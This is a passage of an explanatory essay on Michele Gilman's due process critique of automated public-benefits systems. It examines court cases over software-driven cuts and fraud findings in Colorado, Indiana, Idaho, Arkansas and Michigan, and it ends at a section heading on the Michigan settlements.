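# Michele Gilman's case for due process rights against automated public-benefits systems

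## What does Gilman say automated benefits systems do to due process?

Michele Gilman is a law professor at the University of Baltimore who also represents people too poor to pay for a lawyer. Much of her work concerns the software that US states use to run public benefits such as Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes), food stamps, cash assistance for families, and unemployment insurance. She argues that this software often deprives claimants of procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before it takes a person's life, liberty or property.

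Gilman directs the law school's Saul Ewing Civil Advocacy Clinic and held a fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation (McCausland, *Digital Justice*). During the fellowship she wrote *Poverty Lawgorithms* (Gilman, 2020), a guide that shows other poverty lawyers where to look for an algorithm behind a client's trouble. It covers debt, housing, family law, schools, work and immigration as well as benefits. The benefits chapter is about four pages long, so a reader has to piece together the due process argument from that chapter, the guide's opening principles, and Gilman's talks and interviews.

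One hearing described in those talks illustrates most of Gilman's argument. An elderly disabled client of the clinic relied on home health aides whom Medicaid paid for, and the state cut her hours by half although she was getting sicker. Nobody could tell the family why until the hearing, when the state's expert witness, a nurse, disclosed that the cut came from an algorithm the state had bought from an outside vendor. The nurse could not say what data the algorithm used, which factors it considered or how it weighted them. "It's very hard to cross examine an algorithm," Gilman said in Data & Society's *Lawgorithms*, a public conversation about the guide. She told the same story to the journalist Karen Hao (2020) for MIT Technology Review's *The coming war on the hidden algorithms that trap people in poverty*, which adds that the student lawyer at Gilman's side wondered aloud about having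 to cross-examine the algorithm. This is one lawyer's recollection of one case, so it cannot show how often such things happen.

### What the Constitution requires

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment covers benefits because courts treat them as property. Someone who meets the statutory conditions for food stamps or Medicaid has a legal entitlement to them, called a property interest. A court first decides whether the state has taken a protected interest and, if it has, whether its procedures were good enough.

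The foundation is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, since an eligible person may have nothing to live on while an appeal runs. Before the hearing, the recipient must get notice, which explains what the agency has decided and why, in enough detail to contest it. At the hearing, the recipient must have a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present evidence and arguments in person. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence heard there and give reasons. Benefits agencies call this a fair hearing.

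Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court set out the test that judges now use to decide how much procedure a person is due. They weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedures will produce a wrong result, together with the likely value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court let the government stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing, partly because eligibility for them does not depend on financial need. So the Constitution does not always require a hearing before benefits stop, and a claimant who wants more than the usual procedure has to show that the extra procedure is worth the expense.

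The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, on whom Gilman draws heavily, thinks the *Mathews* test works badly for software. Her *Technological Due Process* (2008) points out that analyzing a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, but benefits everyone whose case is decided by that logic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert charges $40,000 to find out why a program cuts people off, and that the state owes one claimant $1,500. A judge weighing that case alone would be unlikely to order the analysis. But if the same fault has cost 5,000 households $1,500 each, the expert's work would restore $7.5 million. The test can in principle take the whole group into account, but a hearing officer deciding one person's claim has little reason to look beyond it.

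### From missing notice to an empty hearing

Gilman starts well before the hearing, with people who don't know that software played a part in the decision. Claimants who don't know that a formula exists won't ask to see it, and their lawyers often don't know either. In an informal national survey of legal services lawyers and staff that Gilman cites in the guide, no one thought that agencies used automated systems "very frequently" in benefits applications, and 45 percent were unsure whether their clients had faced automated decisions. Gilman puts the true rate at or near 100 percent, because every state uses automated systems to determine eligibility and keep records on applicants. That rate counts software that adds up a household's income as well as software that decides a case, so the comparison is better evidence of what lawyers didn't know than of how much was decided by software.

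Someone who asks how the software works may be told that it is a trade secret. Agencies often buy software under contracts that forbid disclosure, and vendors treat its workings as property. Gilman tells lawyers to expect this objection but says that courts in civil cases have put due process above it. Her two examples are an Idaho dispute over Medicaid care and a Houston case in which teachers challenged a secret formula that rated their performance. The Houston court wrote in 2017 that the developer's trade secrets gave the school district no power to violate its employees' constitutional rights. The ruling let the teachers' claim go forward but did not decide it. Even so, secrecy looks like the barrier that a claimant with a lawyer is most likely to overcome.

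Ignorance inside the agency is harder to overcome than secrecy. According to Gilman, some agencies buy software without competitive bidding or public input and do not understand how it works or how to audit it. As far as Gilman's account goes, the nurse at the Medicaid hearing did not know the answer. A judge can order an agency to hand over a document, but ordering it to explain the software is of little use when nobody on the staff can. Some models are so complicated that even their designers cannot predict every output.

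A claimant who cannot find out how an automated system reached its decision has nothing to examine at a hearing. The right to confront adverse witnesses depends on there being a witness who knows why the agency acted, and the right to present evidence depends on the claimant knowing which facts mattered. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, calls hearings "essentially useless when the black box remains closed". Most claimants also have no legal help, since the United States guarantees a lawyer to criminal defendants but not to people who have lost food or medical care. Gilman said in the Data & Society conversation that 86 percent of civil legal needs go unmet.

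Gilman's last argument is that judges and hearing officers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment. She reports having appeared before judges who thought automated decisions were better than any evidence she could offer. The guide also cites an experiment in which most participants who believed they were in a room on fire followed a robot towards an obscured route and ignored clearly marked exits. A judge has more time to think than someone fleeing a fire, and hears from an opposing lawyer, so the experiment makes the worry plausible but doesn't measure automation bias in a courtroom. Gilman adds that some officials may doubt the algorithm but use it to make a personal judgment look objective, which also harms the claimant.

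### Fixed rules and learned patterns

At the start of the guide, Gilman distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. Some automated decision systems apply fixed rules set by a programmer, such as a food stamp calculator that uses income and household size. Others use machine learning, in which a computer searches large data sets for correlations and uses them to make predictions. Gilman gives certain fraud detection systems as examples of machine learning.

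The problems that Gilman and Citron describe in Colorado and Indiana came from coded rules, document deadlines and standard notices, with no machine learning involved. In a fixed-rule system, someone can find the line of code that cut off a benefit and compare it with the statute, though it is hard to get access and to find a person who understands both the code and the law. Machine learning makes this harder because even a complete printout of the model may not give a reason that a claimant could dispute. Gilman's argument about complexity is strongest for machine-learning systems, but her best-documented early cases involve fixed-rule ones. Those cases do show that even an unsophisticated system can leave people without an explanation.

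### How code changed the law in Colorado

Translating a benefits rule from legal English into code can introduce many errors. Citron cites the federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, and every later decision would then follow a rule that no legislature had passed.

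Something similar happened in the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. By April 2007, Citron found, code writers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One imposed income and asset limits, which neither federal nor state law authorised, on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer. Another denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law. Some rules were too lenient. One let college students have food stamps even if they worked less than the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

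Hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations followed the launch in Colorado. About 2.9 percent of the state's food stamp decisions contained errors before the launch, compared with 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. These rates matter more than the raw totals because human caseworkers also make mistakes, and Colorado's old arrangements had a lower error rate. The computer applied a wrong rule to everyone whose case it handled, so the consistency that supporters of automation cite as a benefit, along with saving money, was part of the problem.

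Gilman retells this episode in the guide and gets two details wrong. She says Colorado wrongly denied health care to foster children, among others, but Citron attributes that error to California's system, CalWIN. She also presents Colorado as an example of lawmaking power passing to private vendors, but state employees wrote the rules into the system, while a private company, EDS, built the engine that ran them. This makes the case more awkward for reformers, because a ban on outsourcing would not have prevented the errors.

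Colorado's programmers also bypassed the public when they unintentionally made new rules. An agency must ordinarily publish a proposed rule change and take public comments before adopting it, a process called notice and comment. This duty is owed to the public at large and is separate from the notice a claimant gets about a decision. (An Arkansas court later faulted a home-care algorithm because it was adopted without notice and comment.) At a hearing in Colorado, the agency might have had the facts wrong or the code might have misapplied the law, and the system kept no audit trail that would show the claimant which. The notices were little help, and one family received seventy-one conflicting ones about Medicaid in six months.

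Caseworkers in Colorado finalised the computer's decisions, but the errors still went through. Citron takes this as strong evidence that a human check adds little when people trust the machine. But she also reports in her footnotes that workers typed in fictitious data to get around faults they had noticed, and that officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. Those workers knew the computer could be wrong but lacked the power to correct it, which is a different problem from automation bias and needs a different remedy.

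### Indiana and the "failure to cooperate"

Gilman cites Indiana for both a large failure and a constitutional ruling. In late 2006 the governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a contract with a group of companies including IBM to automate and privatise eligibility for the state's welfare programmes. Virginia Eubanks puts the contract's value at $1.16 billion in *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (Scientific American). The state encouraged people to apply online instead of at a county office, and about 1,500 state employees moved to private jobs at regional call centres.

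Gilman's guide dates the contract to 2016 and values it at $1.3 billion over ten years. The date must be a mistake for 2006, the year she gives elsewhere, because the lawsuit against the system began in 2008 and ended in 2012.

The guide reports one million denials in three years for "failure to cooperate", 54 percent more than in the previous three years. Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which Gilman cites for this passage, gives one million as the number of applications denied for any reason, so "failure to cooperate" probably accounts for only some of them. The figure also doesn't show how many denials were mistaken. A 54 percent rise implies roughly 650,000 denials in the earlier period and 350,000 more in the later one. Some of those extra applicants will not have qualified, and the recession that began in late 2007 may have increased applications.

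Gilman describes how Indiana's system regularly lost claimants' records and penalised people for a missing document or a mistake on a form that could run to 120 pages. One woman lost Medicaid after she missed a recertification call because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. The ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Indiana branch brought the lawsuit, said applicants might have to send in as many as twenty or thirty documents and that the agency would reject an application if one was missing. After three years the state cancelled its contract with IBM and sued the company, and the state's highest court eventually upheld $78 million in damages in that contract dispute. The claimants' rights came up in a separate case.

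In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled on a class action against the state's Family and Social Services Administration. The opinion describes a partly automated process in which a computer scheduled an interview and a caseworker held it. The applicant then received a form with boxes ticked for the kinds of documents the agency wanted. If something didn't arrive in time, the agency sent a notice with no explanation beyond a code and a stock phrase such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". An applicant who had sent in several documents could not tell which one was missing.

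Both sides agreed that the benefits were property, so they argued over what the notice had to contain. The court followed three federal appeals decisions from 1974 to 1980 about welfare notices in Illinois and held that a notice must give the individual facts behind a denial. The stock phrases gave only a conclusion, and the judges reasoned that without the facts a person could hardly prepare a defence for the one hearing that the Constitution guarantees. Indiana replied that applicants could work out the reason by reading the notice alongside the earlier form. The court rejected this argument and said that information from which a person might deduce the reason "is no process at all".

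The judges also had to consider an exception from *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court accepted less detailed notices where a cut in benefits resulted from an inadvertent error, since an agency cannot explain a mistake it does not know it has made. The Indiana court read the exception narrowly and found that it did not apply, because the agency had meant to deny these applications, even if some of its information was wrong. A state with a fault like Colorado's could still argue that the exception applies because nobody intended the coded rule, a question the court in *Perdue* did not have to decide.

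The court also did not have to examine any software, because the principles on which it condemned the notices would apply equally to notices prepared by a clerk. The decision is therefore solid authority for Gilman's claim that people must get specific reasons, but it is of little use for her claims about trade secrets or models that nobody can explain.

The claimants lost their argument that federal law let the state deny food stamps only to people who *refused* to cooperate. The trial judge had agreed with them, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a failure to cooperate was enough. Sheila Perdue, the named plaintiff, did better on a separate claim under disability law. She had severe hearing loss and struggled to follow her telephone interview, but the interviewer refused her request for one in person. She then went to an agency help centre, got no help with the forms, and filled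 them in as best she could. Months later, according to the ACLU of Indiana, the agency told her that she had failed to cooperate. The court held that the agency owed her reasonable accommodations in applying, though not necessarily a caseworker of her own. For other applicants, the ruling meant that the agency could still deny food stamps over a missing document, but the denial letter had to identify it.

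## How did courts rule when software cut home care?

Unlike the judges in *Perdue*, the federal judge in the Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* had to examine software. The program turned a disabled person's needs into a yearly sum of money, and in 2016 he found it so unreliable that it violated due process. Gilman relies on that case and on one from Arkansas, where an algorithm set how many hours of help people received at home. In both states, Medicaid was paying for care that let people live outside an institution.

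### How Idaho's tool set a budget

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities took part in Idaho's programme. The state gave each of them an annual budget that capped what they could spend on care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that an assessor met the participant, usually with a guardian or relative, and filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, toileting and nursing. The assessor then entered the answers into the state's software, which assigned a dollar amount to each. An entry of "total support" for toileting produced a higher figure than "assistance".

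The software started from a figure called the constant. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant for 2011 to 2012 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which gives $30,167.94 before further adjustments. These figures don't show why K.C.'s age should reduce her budget by $3,190.68. The state had built the tool by running statistical software on participants' records from 2009 and 2010, so finding the reason required examining that process.

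Idaho gathered 3,512 of those records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Among the 2,212 left, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had missing or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million. The state eventually loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that 66 percent of the original sample had gone unused, but that percentage fits the 2,212 records left after the first cull. Of all 3,512 records, 79 percent went unused, so the judge's figure made the data look better than they were.

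Idaho argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control. His better evidence came from the state's own analyst, who found one region substantially underrepresented in the data, which can skew a sample even when it is large enough.

State officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but the agency had never checked how many budgets were too low. It had not recalculated the tool every year, although it knew it should. It had also abolished reconsideration, a process in which a person reviewed the software's figure. While that process existed, 62 percent of reviewed budgets rose. This suggests that the state had removed a check that was catching real mistakes, though it doesn't mean that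 62 percent of all budgets were wrong, because people with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to seek a review.

Idaho pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill accepted that this could be true even if hundreds of participants had too little.

### What due process required in Idaho

The lawsuit began in 2012, after the state cut budgets. Winmill halted the cuts, and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld his order. It held that participants had a property interest in their benefits and that the state's notice was inadequate because it didn't include the reason a budget had gone down, although it did include the completed forms and the calculation.

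By 2016 Idaho was on its third draft of the notice, and Winmill rejected that too. It let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement, such as in a man's ability to dress himself, without saying who had told her about it. The man would then have no way to dispute the claim. Winmill suggested a separate line for the assessor to explain how she had verified the change.

Winmill also found problems with the appeals process. A programme manager first reviewed the file informally and could raise the budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency had defined that phrase, so the manager used her own judgment, and participants she turned down got no reasons. If they went on to a hearing, the officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Winmill held that due process required the agency to write down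 its standards and give reasons for a refusal. This was an easy decision under the *Mathews* test because writing the standards would cost something but would also make hearings quicker.

Explanations would be of little use to participants who couldn't read them. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not specifically pay anyone for time spent on appeals. When a lawyer asked how the agency made sure that appeals got filed for people with no family and no volunteer, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Winmill ordered the state to plan for every participant to have a competent person committed to helping them before it confirmed a cut. This fell short of a right to a lawyer, but it was more than most claimants Gilman describes can expect.

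Courts applied the *Mathews* test most fully in a dispute over a paper booklet that assessors used to score a person's abilities and behaviour. The scores fed into the person's budget. Participants could view but not copy particular questions and answers, and the state kept the booklet out of hearings. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cost it sales and that people might learn to tailor their answers to the test.

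Winmill weighed those harms against the participants' interest, which was large because the scores helped to decide both their budgets and the services available. The risk of error was substantial because assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto three worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and a participant without the booklet could not prove a copying mistake or effectively cross-examine the assessor. A protective order, along with releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets a participant needed, could address most of the publisher's worries. Winmill found a due process violation and told the state to let participants use the relevant pages in appeals.

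His ruling on the tool itself went furthest, because it covered the quality of the software as well as what the state told people about it. He held that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He gave the state 90 days to produce a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly, but didn't prescribe a repair because the two sides' experts disagreed about what would work. He also did not forbid budget limits. He dismissed a claim that the limits discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities, and refused to rule that every budget-driven cut would put a plaintiff at serious risk of being institutionalized.

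Winmill also awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for four years of work, some of it spent investigating the tool. That comes to about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants. The fees illustrate Citron's point that one person's claim rarely justifies the cost of examining a system.

### Did due process defeat trade secrecy?

Gilman cites the 2016 Idaho decision as an example of due process prevailing over trade secrecy, but it is weaker support than her description suggests. The secrecy dispute Winmill resolved was about a publisher's copyright and the confidentiality of a questionnaire. The formula was no longer in dispute, because Idaho had agreed in a partial settlement to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budgeting methods.

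Idaho had earlier claimed that the formula was a trade secret, even though no vendor owned it. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland's *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (2019) describes it as an in-house formula. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the ACLU that the judge ordered its disclosure from the bench within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit and called the secrecy a blatant violation of due process. Gilman is therefore right about who won, but an oral ruling against a state that was hiding its own spreadsheet gives a lawyer limited help against a company defending code it sells.

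A 2023 ruling comes closer to what Gilman needs. Idaho was considering another assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the user's manual. The state asked the court to approve that restriction. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused, writing that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted by the ACLU of Idaho). According to *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023), her ruling still allowed the state to agree on conditional disclosure, supply independent assessors who had the manual and could testify, or choose a different tool. Twenty other states and the District of Columbia used the same scale, so the question could easily come up elsewhere, though a magistrate judge's decision in Idaho would not bind courts there.

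Repairs to Idaho's system have gone slowly. In October 2016 Winmill gave preliminary approval to a settlement under which the state would design a new tool with an outside consultant and advice from participants. According to his order in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho), the work might take two years, and existing budgets would stay in place during that time. The freeze prevented cuts, but by itself it didn't raise budgets that were already too low. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Eppink (2023), told a US Senate committee that they were still litigating more than seven years after winning. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out its orders. The state still had no new system in place when the ACLU of Idaho last updated its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in November 2025, almost fourteen years after the lawsuit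 began.

### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

Until 2016, nurses employed by the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided how many hours of home help a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into ARChoices and began using an algorithm to set the hours. The algorithm sorted people into "resource utilization groups" based on their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire, and each person's group determined their hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* that most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine. The old maximum was 48 hours in the programme for elderly people and 56 in the one for younger adults.

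Almost half of the people in ARChoices lost some services after the switch, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Gilman's 2026 article says that claimants lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. In Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the case Gilman cites, that figure is what the seven plaintiffs alleged about their own hours. The programme had about 8,800 members, and more than half of them had no reduction, so the average for everyone must have been a good deal lower.

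The seven plaintiffs, led by Bradley Ledgerwood, won by arguing that the state had adopted the algorithm without proper notice and comment, not on due process. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours because they were likely to succeed. Gilman treats this as a ruling that the state had failed to give notice, but the final decision on that question came from a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, in May 2018. Griffen noted that the public notice had never mentioned the new way of allocating hours and that a letter had promised participants "the same services", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. He barred the algorithm statewide until the department adopted it properly.

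The department got an emergency rule through a panel of legislators the same week, without public comment, and carried on. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5–2, because the department had "properly promulgated" the emergency rule and so had obeyed the order. Gilman says the court upheld the rule, which is slightly too broad. Justice Shawn Womack framed the main question as whether the agency had broken the terms of the order, and wrote that a judge's disagreement with the reasons for the emergency was no basis for contempt. The court dismissed as moot the separate appeal over Griffen's suspension of the rule, as the dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records.

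By then the state had gone through the ordinary procedure, taking public comments and holding five hearings. Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018, so the state lawfully resumed using the same algorithm. This supports Gilman's view that notice and comment can delay a system but does not set an accuracy standard for it.

### The case for a standard formula

The state had a serious argument for taking the decision away from nurses. In *Court Ordered Information*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. When Griffen's ruling left Arkansas without one, a federal official, George Failla, wrote that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Arkansas had reason to comply because the federal government paid about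 70 percent of the programme's costs.

The ban also hurt people who needed care. By June 2018 the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 participants waiting for a yearly assessment. By October the backlog had grown to almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the lawsuit, replied that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. He said that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that before 2016 nurses had used an electronic assessment but made the final decision themselves.

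Two nurses may well give different hours to people with the same needs, while a formula would treat them alike if it received the same answers. But an assessor still has to decide whether a person needs "assistance" or "total support", so a formula doesn't remove all discretion. Idaho's old reconsideration process suggests a middle course, in which software proposes a figure and a person can change it. Under the rulings, a state could try that or use a formula alone, provided it can explain and defend the results.

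### Arkansas notices under the Constitution

The first federal due process case over Arkansas's home care cuts began under Ledgerwood's name but ended as *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, named for its remaining plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. After a three-day trial in October 2016, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the state could not cut her hours until it sent her a notice that adequately explained why. The notice had to use plain language, refer specifically to the method where applicable, and give as much detail as was reasonably practicable about her health and the reduced benefits. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The department revised its notices.

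Jacobs won only part of *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards and dismissed her complaints about hearings without deciding them. Winmill had accepted a similar argument about standards in Idaho seven months earlier. Marshall gave his reasons orally, and the written judgment does not repeat them. One plausible difference is that Idaho's managers were applying an undefined phrase, whereas Arkansas used a formula, which is a kind of standard even if hardly anyone understands it.

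In January 2019 Arkansas replaced the algorithm with another. Nurses from a private company, Optum, visited people at home and asked a set of questions, and software used the answers to place each person in a tier. Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore had each been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. Under the new system, Elder lost all of her care and the other two had theirs reduced. They appealed and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as Medicaid rules allow when an appeal is on time, but the state cut it anyway and they went without for two to three months.

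The department conceded this but called it a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that it was routine. They said the department's computers were programmed to end or reduce benefits no later than the tenth day after a notice, and that at least 30 people who appealed in time had lost care until a lawyer stepped in. If that is true, the fault lay partly in software that did not measure anyone's needs, and even a perfectly accurate assessment would not have helped people whose care stopped before their appeal was heard.

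The officials the three sued asked for qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Elder v. Gillespie* the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the case. It held that people have a clearly established right to adequate notice when the state reduces or ends their benefits, and saw no fundamental difference between Dearmore's claim and Jacobs's. The judges cited similar decisions about Medicaid cuts in Idaho, Alaska, North Carolina and Illinois. At this stage they had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and they said the officials might still qualify for immunity later.

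No court decided whether the allegations were true. Arkansas settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

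## What happened when Michigan automated fraud findings?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often months or years after the state had paid them benefits. Arkansas and Idaho used software to decide how much help people would get. Gilman's 2026 article opens with the Michigan case. More than a decade of lawsuits over it produced both the largest payments and the biggest legal defeat in the American cases she discusses.

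Michigan badly needed money when it ordered MiDAS. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that unemployment had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis and that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General also found that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. MiDAS cost $47 million. Gilman reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators, when it adopted the system.

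### How an accusation became a debt

Judge David Lawson described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in the Eastern District of Michigan based on documents and testimony. A case could start when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer paid and the benefits a person claimed, or when a former employer objected to the claim. MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact got it through an online account and had ten days to reply, while those who used paper had fourteen. If no reply came in time, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud.

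People who replied could also be found to have committed fraud. Judge Alice Batchelder reproduced the form's questions in her partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The form asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the system ignored the answer "no". The form then asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Choosing "I needed the money" or saying that someone else had filed the claim led to a fraud finding. Four other answers led to a finding that she had been overpaid by mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automated process, and no answer let her say that she had qualified for benefits.

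After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued three notices. Two had the same title and form number but different contents, and the third demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the benefits. Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, had received $7,095 in benefits and was billed $35,475. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official, said most states charged a penalty of 10 to 15 percent.

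The person had thirty days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a letter demanding the money with interest, and if she didn't pay, it arranged to take her state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. Because MiDAS searched records going back six years, many of the people it accused had long since stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check their accounts.

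Gilman takes much of her account from the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The federal appeals court ruled before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so it had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Later evidence contradicted some of them. Gilman repeats the claim that the agency sent no emails or letters telling people to check their accounts. The agency did email people who had chosen electronic contact and mailed the forms to others, though the emails were vague and some letters went to old addresses. Lawson noted in the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022) that someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding. Gilman also repeats the allegation that no human took part, but agency employees opened the fraud cases against all four remaining plaintiffs.

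The evidence did support the complaint about the forms' content. Lawson found that the questionnaire gave "almost no notice whatsoever of the alleged misconduct" and did not warn people that not responding would count as fraud. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to make clear in the title that the form concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake, but the agency did neither.

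### How averaging wages created false discrepancies

One fault in MiDAS could make honest claimants appear to have lied. The system spread a claimant's wages for a quarter evenly over its thirteen weeks, then compared the result with her weekly benefit claims. In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the remaining five. MiDAS would divide her $5,200 in wages by thirteen and assign $400 to every week, so all five of those reports would look false.

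Something like this seems to have happened to Khadija Cole, another plaintiff. The agency's notice said she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks in 2014. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and added a penalty of $18,824. CSG had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Weekly pay slips could expose the mistake, but a claimant would not know to send them because the questionnaire did not tell her which weeks the agency doubted and why.

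### How many accusations were wrong?

Gilman says that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people. According to state evidence in the federal lawsuit, the system played a part in 67,740 fraud findings. One person could receive several findings, which may explain some of the difference. The best-known error figure comes from a review of 22,427 automated findings, 93 percent of which did not involve fraud. In her introduction, Gilman applies that percentage to all the accusations, but she later correctly limits it to the findings reviewed.

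It is less clear who did the review. The 2019 appeals ruling credited Michigan's Auditor General, whereas Gilman says the agency checked its own work. In another ruling, the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (March 2021), Lawson noted that the state had never produced the report attributed to the Auditor General and that the plaintiffs had taken the figure from news articles. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) refers to "an initial state review". The agency therefore seems more likely to have done the review, and it had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

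Ninety-three percent of 22,427 is about 20,900 false positives, or fraud accusations against people who had not committed fraud. That is at least 31 percent of the 67,740 findings. A false positive could still involve an overpayment, since people may misreport their wages by accident. Kristen Mendyk, a third plaintiff, conceded that she had reported the wrong amount but said she had not meant to. MiDAS could not distinguish mistakes from fraud because its programming could not assess intent.

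### Did it help when staff took part?

The 93 percent figure doesn't cover findings that agency staff made, so it can't show how much a human reviewer would have helped. The number of findings the state later reversed, which a Fox17 headline that Gilman cites put at 44,000 by August 2017, gives a rough indication. If those reversals all came from the 67,740 findings, then the state also reversed about 23,000, or roughly half, of the 45,000 findings outside the review. Staff probably made some of those 45,000 findings, but others may have been fully automated, so the reversal rate isn't an error rate for human decisions.

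Human review was a weak safeguard because staff who decided a case had to apply the same "logic trees" as the software, which required a fraud finding whenever a person failed to answer. In the file of Michelle Davison, the fourth plaintiff, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and it did not resend the form when she gave a new address. It still found fraud, and Davison won her appeal in 2017.

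CSG had proposed a slightly better design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner could reject it with a manager's approval. But the firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh, a reluctance that may have been a useful check.

According to Batchelder, people who appealed came to hearings without any information about why MiDAS had accused them, and the agency failed to answer more than 90 percent of calls to the number on its notices. She adds that when some judges objected to private messages from the agency explaining its findings, the agency took those judges off fraud appeals. Batchelder was describing evidence that a jury had yet to weigh. If it is accurate, these hearings did not meet the standard of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which requires an impartial official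 and a chance to answer the agency's case.

### The Zynda and Bauserman settlements

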